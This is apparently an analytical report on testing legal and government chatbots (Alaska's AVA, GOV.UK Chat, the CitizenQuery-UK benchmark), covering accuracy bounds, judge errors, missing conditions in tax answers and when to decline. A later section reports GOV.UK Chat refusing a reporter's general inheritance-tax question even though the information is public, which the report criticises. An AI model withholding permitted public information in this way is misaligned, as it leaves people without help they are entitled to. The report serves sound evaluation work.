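The formula is meant for questions drawn at random from those the public would ask, but the AVA team picked theirs. Some closely follow headings in the Alaska Court System's *Background Information about Probate*. The court's heading "How long does a probate take?" became "How long does a probate case take?", and the questions about alternatives to probate are nearly identical too. Since the team built AVA's knowledge base from frequently asked questions, wordings like these should be among the easiest for it to match, and people who have never heard the word "probate" will word their questions differently.

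Other choices made the test harder than real use. The core list includes complicated questions and ones that AVA had failed before. The lists don't show which effect is larger, so the true limit after sixteen clean answers could be above or below 17%.

Before launch, the team had no conversations with the public to sample. The court now has transcripts. If it drew 299 answers from them at random and all were good, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are bad. Runyon recommends sampling answers for human review and scrutinizing the riskier conversations most closely. Both are sensible, as long as the reviewers count the random sample separately from the riskier conversations.

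Legal experts did a larger review of Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, reading more than 5,300 of its interactions to find and correct errors, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory. Its makers report 99% accuracy, up from 70% with an early model. At that rate, 5,300 answers would include about 53 wrong ones, enough to study for patterns, while a test of sixteen questions would probably find none.

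Tuning is a more serious problem for the bound than the choice of questions. LawDroid improved AVA's answers after seeing how it did on the test, so later scores partly measure how well the company fixed those answers. In the extreme case, a chatbot with stored replies to the sixteen test questions would always get a perfect score, however often it failed on other questions, and the formula's bound on its failure rate would be meaningless.

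The usual remedy is to withhold some questions from the developers. Once someone fixes AVA in response to a failure on one of them, that question joins the tuned set and can't be withheld again.

Answers also vary between attempts. If AVA gave a bad answer to each of the sixteen questions one time in ten, it would still get through the whole list without an error in 18.5% of rounds. Asking every question five times would almost certainly expose the problem, but would require five times as much marking. The n in the bound would still be 16, because the 80 answers would come from the same sixteen questions rather than from 80 random ones.

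The result applies only to the version the team tested. OpenAI and other companies retire old models and release new ones, and Martin expects to check AVA regularly and update its instructions or model as this happens. A new model may handle the same retrieved page differently, so the team has to restart the count after each change of model. The team cannot add 16 clean answers from the old version to 16 from the new one and claim the bound for 32.

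### What a small fixed list can catch

Software engineers keep lists of past failures and check for them again whenever they change a program. This is called regression testing, and AVA's core list works well for it. If the chatbot once gave the wrong order for paying creditors and the team corrected it, asking about creditors after every update will show whether the error has come back. It doesn't matter here that the team chose the question and tuned the system on it, because they only want to know whether the fix still works.

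The list is short enough that staff can go through it after each change and compare the old and new answers side by side. When an answer gets worse, they should ask the question several more times before blaming the update, because the difference may be chance.

A short list will also reveal a widespread breakdown. If an update made 20% of answers wrong, and affected the core questions as often as any others, at least one of the sixteen core answers would be wrong 97% of the time. If it made only 2% wrong, the list would miss the problem 72% of the time.

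The team could make the list more useful by adding the question about legal help and one or two about violence at home, which need only a short check that AVA directs people elsewhere. It could drop either "Which bills do I pay first?" or "Which creditors do I pay first?", unless it wants to see whether AVA answers both the same way. Each round could also include some new questions from the transcripts. Marking 30 random ones a week would take five hours, and the team would reach 300 in ten weeks if the system stayed the same.

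### Complete accuracy and the available alternatives

Marz told NBC News that for this project "we need to be 100% accurate". On other technology projects, she is happy to release a basic version and improve it. She wanted a higher standard for AVA because people would act on its answers, and a wrong or incomplete one could do great damage to a family or an estate.

No test of this kind can show that a chatbot meets her standard, because the zero-failure bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Testers must also decide what counts as accurate, since an answer can be entirely true and still leave out a step with a deadline.

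The team lowered its expectations of AVA. Marz said they had wanted to replicate what human facilitators do, but were not confident that a chatbot could, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court tells users that AVA cannot give legal advice or tell them what to do in their case. Several of the test questions ask for that, so markers also have to decide whether an answer gives information or advice. The warning stayed even after the testing. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, explains it as a recognition that no system can guarantee a perfect answer every time.

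AVA's warning is more practical than New York's was, because every answer is meant to link to the pages it is based on. A careful reader can catch an answer that contradicts its source. The links help less when AVA uses the wrong page or omits a step described on a page it never retrieved, because the answer will still match the linked page.

The case for releasing an imperfect AVA depends on what help people would otherwise have. Runyon cites the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, as finding that low-income Americans cannot afford adequate legal help in 92% of civil matters. The Alaska Bar Rag (2026), the state bar's newspaper, reports that volunteer lawyers in Alaska reached 685 people in 2025 through clinics and a website that allows each user three questions a year. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation notes that people without lawyers have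 always pieced together help, some of it from sources never designed for the purpose. Many will now ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may not keep to Alaska's rules, and they could be better off with AVA even if it is sometimes wrong.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't establish how accurate AVA needs to be. People can also use the court's self-help pages, which are AVA's only source. For those able to find and understand the right page, a wrong answer from AVA is worse than having no chatbot. The harm from a mistake also depends on the subject. A mistake about how to get a death certificate means someone has to make a phone call, while a mistake about which creditors to pay first could cost the estate money.

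The court could measure this by putting the same new questions to AVA, to a general-purpose chatbot and to its own facilitators, and by asking volunteers to find the answers on the self-help pages. Lawyers could then mark all the answers without knowing where each came from. With 100 questions, there would be 400 answers, which would take about 67 hours to mark at ten minutes each.

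## GOV.UK Chat and its tax answers

AVA deals with one branch of law, while GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, takes questions on everything from passports to pensions. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, reports a single accuracy figure of 90% across all topics. Around the launch in May 2026, tax specialists and consumer journalists tried it on ordinary tax questions and got several misleading answers. The chatbot may be less accurate on tax than on other topics, or the testers may have run into some of the 10% of bad answers that the average allows for. We can't tell which from the published figures, although the government may well have the data to do so.

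### How the chatbot builds an answer

GOV.UK has about 700,000 pages. According to the chatbot's official transparency record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, filtering, mainly for personal data, leaves about 100,000 of them, split into some 700,000 short sections that the chatbot can search. The sources do not include the internal manuals of the tax authority, HMRC, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

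A simple filter rejects any question containing something that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. The language model then classifies the message and picks a type of response from a fixed list, so a request for advice is handled differently from a question of fact. The model drafts an answer from the retrieved sections, then a language model checks the draft for advice, tone and quality, and users see only drafts that pass. The record lists one language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for routing, writing and checking. If the same model writes and checks a draft, its check may miss a gap it overlooked while writing.

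The Government Digital Service lists six criteria by which the developers judge each version. Answers should follow the retrieved guidance (groundedness), get the facts right (factual accuracy) and include all the necessary details (factual completeness). They should also address the question, and the chatbot should properly handle questions outside its scope (relevance and answer rate). The system should perform consistently (reliability) and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content (reputational safety). Each change has to improve at least one of these without compromising the others.

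The team avoids fixes aimed at single questions because the chatbot covers too many topics for that to work. This partly protects the chatbot's test scores from the kind of tuning that made AVA's scores hard to interpret. But a known wrong answer may remain uncorrected until the team improves the whole system.

### From prototype to launch

The first prototype, from July 2023, used OpenAI's technology. The team tested it in five phases, three of them inside government, and ended by inviting 1,000 people to try it. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

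A pilot on the website followed in November 2024. It covered business rules and support, including tax, according to *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024), a notice from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. In the pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In October 2025 the team put a version running on Claude into a test edition of the government's iPhone app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

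All users of the app got the chatbot on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and it officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had used it, and the Government Digital Service reported that it performed as well as in the app pilot. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) sets out a plan to also offer the chatbot across the website, where it would reach far more people. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chatbot as experimental.

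### What the 90% measures

The team scored 1,084 of the web pilot's answers, about one in 22. It also reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope from the app pilot, half of all the questions people asked in that pilot. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%.

Some of that rise is surely real, since the models improved and the team reworked the search, but its size is less certain because an easier mix of questions would also raise the score. The Government Digital Service did not say which questions the 76% came from, and the web pilot focused on business while the later figure covers all topics.

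Assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The answers they failed had often dealt with only part of the question, so much of the 10% was partly right and may still have helped somebody. Pass-or-fail marking also gives the same result whether an answer omits a minor step or the income limit for a benefit.

The Government Digital Service published no accuracy figure for tax or any other single topic, but it said that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. In its CitizenQuery-UK tests, the Open Data Institute found those assistants generally accurate but sometimes badly wrong.

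### Three questions about money

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes free guidance on tax, asked the chatbot a series of common questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the results. One question was whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said it would not.

Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver can owe tax on a gain they never received in cash. Suppose a woman buys a flat for £150,000, lets it out, and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. She has made a gain of £100,000, even though she received nothing. If the flat had always been her only home, a relief would normally cover the whole gain and the chatbot's answer would be right.

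Writing as a pensioner receiving £33,000 a year, LITRG also asked whether the "heating payment" had to be returned. The chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But people must repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with the same pension and £3,000 in part-time wages would have to. The chatbot then suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line.

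The childcare example comes from The Times, which reported criticism by Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, says Neidle's examples concerned the income thresholds for tax-free childcare and the rules on capital gains. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes one exchange about a parent whose income rises from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would stay eligible for tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

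There is a limit. A parent loses eligibility once their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. Adjusted net income is, roughly, taxable income from all sources minus certain deductions, such as pension contributions and gifts to charity. The parent in the question would have exactly £100,000, so "you stay eligible" could be correct. The government department responsible for the chatbot told National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the answers to Neidle's questions were appropriate, which is defensible on the figures alone.

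But a parent who has not heard of the limit could lose the support because of £200 of bank interest or a small pay rise. They also wouldn't know that paying more into a pension might keep them under the limit.

### A rule without its condition

All three answers are right for some of the people who might ask. In each, the chatbot gave a rule that fits many cases but omitted or delayed the fact that decides whether it fits the user's case. An omitted condition is harder to notice than an invention like AVA's law school, because every sentence in the answer may agree with the guidance, and a user who follows the link has to notice what is missing.

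Retrieval makes such gaps likely, because the condition may be under another heading or on a page the search does not pick. A test by the consumer organisation Which? fits this explanation. Asked about a landlord's tax, the chatbot said that rent is taxable and that the first £1,000 is tax-free, and gave two reporting limits and a registration deadline. It did not say that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction. It also did not mention Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000.

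When Which? asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot explained it in detail. It therefore had access to the guidance but didn't mention it when answering the question about rent. Outsiders can't tell whether the search missed the page or found it and the model left the guidance out.

The developers' automated scores can help detect omissions. They include factual precision, which is the share of an answer's facts that are correct, and factual recall, which is the share of an ideal answer's facts that the chatbot included. If the landlord answer contains five facts, all correct, and omits three, its precision is 100% and its recall is 5/8, or 63%. But recall counts every fact equally, so an answer about childcare that included nine facts out of ten would score 90% even if the missing one was the £100,000 limit.

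Testers can look for omitted conditions by asking versions of a question on both sides of a limit, and one that leaves the deciding fact out:

| What the user says | Total taxable income | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pension of £33,000, no other income | £33,000 | No repayment |
| Pension of £33,000 and £3,000 in wages | £36,000 | Repayment likely |
| Pension of £33,000 | Unknown | Gives the limit on total income before any verdict, or asks about other income |

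A chatbot that bases its answer only on the pension would pass on the first row and fail on the other two. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the chatbot interprets new questions in light of previous ones, so testers could add a version in which the user mentions the wages a few messages earlier.

After the web pilot, the team enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. That may not help here, because the question about the heating payment is clear but leaves out a relevant fact. LITRG advises users to give as much information as possible, but a pensioner who doesn't know that wages count towards the limit may not think to mention them.

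The chatbot sometimes handles conditions well. LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, a question that also gives one amount and no other details about the person's circumstances. The chatbot correctly said that the sum was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other factors could still require a return and encouraged the user to check.

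### How little 1,338 answers say about tax

LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged its samples were much smaller than the government's. The Which? test covered only a few subjects. Like the reporters in New York, both organisations chose their questions by hand, so their tests are weak evidence of how often the chatbot misleads people. Even a chatbot that answered 90% of tax questions correctly would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong in a set of ten.

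The government's sample is large, but it covers every topic. For n answers drawn at random, of which a fraction a is accurate, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

GOV.UK sorts its services and information under sixteen headings, including "Money and tax" (Government Digital Service, *Download the GOV.UK app*, 2025). If people had asked about all sixteen equally often, each would have accounted for about 84 of the 1,338 answers.

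| Part of the sample | Answers | Margin of error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1,338 | ±1.6 points |
| A topic with a fifth of the questions | 268 | ±3.6 points |
| One of sixteen equal topics | 84 | ±6.4 points |
| A topic with 1% of the questions | 13 | about ±16 points |

These margins may be too narrow. The Government Digital Service did not say that it chose the 1,338 questions at random. Users in the app pilot also asked about four questions each, and one person's questions tend to be about the same subject, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

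A serious weakness in tax would barely affect the overall figure. If tax were one of sixteen equal topics and the chatbot got only 60% of tax questions right, 92% accuracy elsewhere would still produce an average of 90%. Yet 84 tax answers are enough to detect a gap that wide, because a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The number of tax answers may well be higher, since tax was among the subjects most in demand after the quiet release. The Government Digital Service could learn a lot about LITRG's complaint by sorting the answers it has already marked by topic.

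Sorting would not help with narrower subjects. If one tax question in twenty were about capital gains, the sample would contain about four of them, and one mistake would change the capital gains score by 25 points. To measure all sixteen topics as precisely as the overall average, the team would have to mark about 21,400 answers, nearly one for every question in the web pilot. To measure each topic to within three points, it would have to mark about 6,200 in total.

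### Deliberate attacks and ordinary questions

Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction", according to Public Sector Network. That description best fits the work on jailbreaking, deliberately manipulating a language model into producing inappropriate or harmful content. People made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots, and the guardrails stopped them all. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister reported the same result to Parliament for the October 2025 pilot.

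This was an achievement, since the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team had run into the problem in its own earlier testing. If the 508 attempts were a random sample of all future attacks on an unchanged system, the zero-failure bound would be about 0.6%. But attackers look for untried methods rather than choosing at random, and once one works, others can copy it. The attempts also came from two pilots a year apart, with different versions of the chatbot.

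The figure also depends on recognising attacks. If the count came from the guardrails' own records, the 508 would not include any attack they missed. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI systems, took part in the security checks. The chatbot was resilient overall in them, but according to the transparency record, nobody can guarantee that every future attack will fail.

The questions about the gift, the heating payment and childcare were ordinary questions, not attacks. A filter for abuse isn't designed to block a polite answer that leaves out an income limit. In 2024 the Government Digital Service assured people that everyday use would not expose them to harmful content. That may be true of offensive material, but a wrong answer about tax can also do harm, mainly to people who ask in good faith. Someone who tricks the chatbot into saying something absurd knows what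 they have done, so the damage is mostly to the government's reputation. A test report should therefore give separate results for attacks and ordinary questions.

### When the chatbot declines to answer

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gives, then out of 1,000 in-scope questions it gets 792 right and 88 wrong, and leaves 120 unanswered. Its accuracy across all in-scope questions would be 79%.

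Declining more often reduces errors, but the price depends on how well the system can tell which of its answers are bad. Suppose it declined another 100 of the 1,000 questions:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 792 | 88 | 120 | 90.0% |
| Decline 100 more at random | 702 | 78 | 220 | 90.0% |
| Decline 100 more, including 40 it would get wrong | 732 | 48 | 220 | 93.8% |

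Refusing questions at random doesn't improve accuracy, and it deprives 90 people of a correct answer to spare ten a wrong one. If the questions to refuse are chosen better, 60 people lose a correct answer and 40 avoid a wrong one. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and h the harm of a wrong one, and count a refusal as zero. Answering is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)h, or

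p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A single standard for all topics will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

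Wrong answers about tax can do considerable harm because the user bears the consequences. The terms of use in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) make users responsible for checking that answers are accurate. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Since the app keeps telling people to check answers, Which? thinks they are unlikely to escape a penalty by blaming the chatbot.

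A reporter testing GOV.UK Chat asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, she got a message saying that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines, which suggests that the system had drafted an answer and then blocked it. Rephrasing the question did not help. The refusals were questionable because GOV.UK publishes the rules on gifts, allowances and exemptions, and the chatbot could have set them out without recommending any of them.

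The chatbot withheld general information from someone whose question sounded like a request for advice, and gave LITRG a flat "no" about a gift whose tax depends on personal circumstances. Stricter checks for advice would probably produce more refusals like the one about inheritance tax and do little to prevent answers like the one about the gift. A rule to withhold uncertain answers could also let the gift answer through, because nothing in the reported reply sounded uncertain.

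The government has intermediate options. Where GOV.UK does not fully answer a question, the developers have the chatbot give a partial answer and direct the user to the most relevant guidance. They could extend this to answers that depend on something the user has not said. For the heating payment, the reply would begin with the £35,000 limit on total income and let the pensioner add up their own income. The government can also decline a whole category of requests. For example, it does not offer translated answers because it cannot yet guarantee their accuracy. It could likewise respond to questions about gifts of property with only a link to the guidance until the chatbot does well on a test of that subject.

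How often the chatbot should refuse also depends on what happens to people afterwards. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the chatbot is meant to reduce that load, so a refusal that leads to a phone call defeats part of its purpose. The Government Digital Service wants to raise the answer rate above 88%, which will probably mean attempting harder questions. It eventually hopes to pass users to a department's advisers within the same conversation. A refusal would then be less of an inconvenience, and the chatbot could decline more of the questions it is likely to get wrong.

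## CitizenQuery-UK and answers far below the average

CitizenQuery-UK is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, released it in February 2026 with researchers from NASA and several universities. It covers the same subjects as GOV.UK Chat, but the models it tests have to answer from what they learned in training, without looking anything up on GOV.UK.

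For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to write nine questions per page, each with a reference answer based only on that page. Cleaning left 22,066 question-answer pairs in 16 domains, such as benefits and driving, and 139 subdomains. To make the questions sound natural, the team modelled them on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. Each question also has an invented asker, and the tested model receives that person's age group, education, income and region along with the question.

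Every page supplies the same number of questions, so a subject's weight in the average depends on how many pages GOV.UK has about it, which may have little to do with its share of traffic. The labels would let anyone calculate accuracy by domain or by type of asker, but the published scores are for whole models only, so they don't show in which domain accuracy is lowest.

### From an answer to a score

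A small classifier first detects abstentions, which are replies in which the model refuses, says it doesn't know, or corrects a mistaken assumption without answering the question. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer. Abstentions skip the remaining steps and do not affect the model's average.

Next, a language model splits the answer into single claims. For example, "You can apply online if you are over 18 and live in England" contains three claims. The team split the reference answers in the same way beforehand. The approach comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that long answers often mix supported and unsupported information, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses too much detail.

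A model judge then checks whether the reference answer supports each claim. CitizenQuery-UK uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for both splitting and checking. If an answer has N claims, S of them supported, and the reference has K facts, the score F is

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and F is the F1@K score, a kind of average of the two that stays low if either one is low. Suppose the reference has eight facts and the answer makes 12 claims, six of them supported. Precision is 50%, recall is 75% and the score is 0.60. If nine of the 12 claims are supported, precision is 75%, recall reaches its cap of 100% and the score is 0.86.

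Recall in this formula depends only on how many claims are supported, not on which facts they cover, so an answer that repeated one supported claim eight times would get a perfect score.

The formula counts every fact equally, as does the automated recall score for GOV.UK Chat. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) lists equal weighting among the assumptions behind claim-by-claim scoring, which Min and colleagues tested on biographies.

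### A high median and a long tail

The team tested 11 models, first without showing them any example answers (a zero-shot test). The four models it labels ChatGPT answered a sample of 500 questions, and the other seven answered 7,355. The last column below gives the largest share of answers that could have scored zero, calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

| Model | Questions | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Abstention | Most possible zeros |
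|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 7,355 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7,355 | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.16% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7,355 | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 7,355 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7,355 | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.22% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.320 | 0.40% | 14.2% |
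| GPT-5.2 | 500 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | 14.1% |

Every model's median score is higher than its mean, so each has some answers that score far below its typical one. The difference is largest for the OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 has a higher median than Llama 3.3 (0.956 against 0.923), but its mean is lower and its scores vary much more.

GPT-5.2's low scores must be concentrated in a small part of the test. The middle half of its scores spans only 0.098, and the median is 0.956, so at least three quarters of its answers scored about 0.86 or more. The mean is only 0.810, so the lowest quarter must average about 0.47 or less.

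The published figures are not enough to recover the individual scores, but they allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose 15% of GPT-5.2's answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.95. The mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the reported 0.810 and 0.329. Every answer in the worst tenth would then score zero, so the tail mean (the average score of a fixed fraction of the worst answers) would be zero for that tenth.

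To match the reported mean and standard deviation exactly, 14% of answers would have to score zero and the rest 0.944. This is also the most zeros possible. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, the share of zeros z cannot exceed

z ≤ s² / (s² + m²)

Given GPT-5.2's reported mean, median, standard deviation and middle half, its worst tenth of scores can average at most about 0.18, even if it had fewer zeros and more scores slightly above zero. Llama 3.3's mean and standard deviation alone imply that its worst tenth averages at least 0.20. So GPT-5.2 did better than Llama 3.3 on a typical question but worse on its worst tenth.

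Sample size probably doesn't explain this gap. GPT-5.2's 14% is about 70 of 500 answers, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the low end is well above Llama 3.3's maximum of 6.2%. A list of GPT-5.2's 500 scores would show whether there is a cluster at zero.

### What could produce a score of zero

An answer scores zero only if the judge finds no support for any of its claims. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 14 more claims than the reference answers, so many must have had 20 or more. Even a badly wrong answer about a benefit will usually get something right, such as who pays it or where to apply. It would be strange for one answer in seven from a strong model to match nothing in the reference, so there is reason to suspect the scoring.

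The judge makes mistakes. Lage and Ostermann compared Llama 3.1's verdicts on biographies with those of human annotators. For the most accurate system, Llama 3.1 found support for 62.5% of the claims, while the annotators found support for 71.5%. For the least accurate system, Llama 3.1's figure was slightly higher than the annotators', at 45.3% against 42.5%.

This is the pattern to expect from an imperfect judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for answers marked right or wrong. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The accuracy the judge reports will on average be

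p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, a slice where the chatbot is 95% accurate appears to be 87% accurate, and one where it is 30% accurate appears to be 48%. The gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 39, so such a judge makes a weak slice look closer to the others than it is.

Scattered mistakes of this kind cannot explain a cluster of zeros. Even if the judge wrongly rejected half of all supported claims at random, an answer with 20 supported claims would score zero only about once in a million times. The zeros must have a cause that affects all of an answer's claims at once, such as a faulty reference answer, an empty or truncated reply, or a judge that misreads the whole reference.

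Some of the reference answers look faulty. In one of the three sample pairs in the paper, an employer under 18 cannot afford to give an employee a tax refund. The reference answer says the money usually arrives within three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days". Three annotators checked a sample of 100 pairs. If they had found no errors, the zero-failure bound on the error rate would still be 3%, or about 650 pairs in the whole dataset.

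Older benchmarks have had worse problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked parts of 15 popular benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model had apparently got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions or wrong reference answers accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. Still, no model got everything right on most of the cleaned-up tests.

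But faulty references should lower every model's scores, and Claude 4.5 Haiku could have scored zero on at most 4.2% of its questions. References that no good answer could match would therefore explain only a small part of GPT-5.2's tail of low scores, unless the 500-question sample was unusually bad.

The similarity between the OpenAI models is more suspicious. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5.2 differ in age and ability, yet their maximum shares of zeros are all between 14.1% and 14.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, reaches 13.1% on the larger set of questions, so the smaller sample probably isn't the cause. The models may share a weakness, or the scoring may have failed because of the form of their answers or the way the test collected them.

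One possible explanation is the limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per reply. A model that reasons before it answers could use up the limit and return nothing. That might affect o3 and GPT-5.2, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same pattern even though they do not reason before answering.

Someone could find out by reading the 70 or so lowest-scoring answers from GPT-5.2, which would take about 12 hours at ten minutes each. Comparing the four models question by question would also help. If all four models scored zero on the same questions, the references would be the first thing to check.

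### Correct claims that the reference leaves out

An answer can also score too low because it contains true information that the reference omits. Reference answers average about 500 characters, and the judge counts any claim the reference doesn't support as unsupported. If a model covers all 12 facts in a reference and adds 14 other true claims, its precision is 12/26 and its score is only 0.63.

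GPT-5.2's answers had about that many extra claims, yet its median score was 0.956, which is possible only if the judge found support for at least 92% of the claims. One reference fact can support several claims, and a minority of very long answers may account for many of the extra ones. But the team's reviewers found that the claims rarely overlapped, so the judge probably accepted many claims that were plausible but not in the reference. If so, the high scores are inflated, and some false claims will have passed.

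The CitizenQuery-UK team compared 100 outputs from its scoring process with human judgments and found only minor differences in the verdicts on claims. This gives some reassurance about the average, but a sample of 100 may contain very few answers far below it.

A stronger judge would help. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three more recent models as judges, and they agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. Splitting answers into claims may also not always be worthwhile. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that checked claims one by one with judges that read the whole answer. The whole-answer method was more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other three.

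It is also possible to correct for a judge's errors. Lee and colleagues have people mark a sample of answers to estimate q₀ and q₁, then solve the equation above for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the judge's error rates in the test differ from those in the marked sample, this division can greatly magnify the resulting bias. Testers who want accurate figures for a sensitive slice therefore need people to mark answers from that slice.

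The choice of scoring method can change the findings. *OpenGovCorpus*, by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, reported strong gains when models first saw some example answers. It presented an earlier version of the benchmark, with 7,500 pairs and different scoring methods. In CitizenQuery-UK, showing models three examples lowered the mean score of six models and raised that of the other five.

### Harmful answers with good scores

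The Open Data Institute published several wrong chatbot answers that could have done harm. In one, GPT-OSS-20B misdescribed Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to its answer, only the guardian of a child who has died can claim the benefit, and receiving other benefits for the child rules out a claim. This would keep a grandparent who believed it from applying.

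Llama 3.1 8B's answer to one question wrongly described a court order as necessary to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead a parent to pay unnecessary legal costs. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland, where it is not. Its answer to a small charity gave the standard tax return deadline and included no question about the charity's legal form, which determines both the return and the deadline.

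An answer with an error like these can still score well. If it makes 25 claims and only the one about the court order is false, its precision is 96% and its score can be 0.98, well above the average for any model. The lowest-scoring tenth of answers may therefore include few of the most harmful ones. To find those, testers would have to give the decisive facts more weight, or fail any answer that gets one of them wrong.

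Chatbots that can search the web have made similar mistakes. For *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave investment advice without correcting the figure. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next.

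GOV.UK Chat's access to current guidance should prevent some of these errors, so CitizenQuery-UK's results are a poor guide to how often that chatbot is wrong. They are more relevant to people who ask a general-purpose model government questions when it does not look up the answer. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, answer quality varied most on specialised or less common questions. Users are also least likely to know someone who can spot a mistake in the answers to those questions.

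### Models that almost never decline

Every model abstained on less than 2% of the questions, with or without examples. Even these rates may be overestimates, because the classifier wrongly labelled 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions, and most of the models had abstention rates lower than that.

GPT-5.2 abstained once in 500 questions. If its 70 or so lowest scores reflect real failures, it almost never abstained when it was about to fail. A refusal would have warned the user, but a long, fluent answer gives little sign that anything is wrong. If the model had declined only those questions, its average on the rest would have been about 0.94. GOV.UK Chat, by comparison, leaves 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered.

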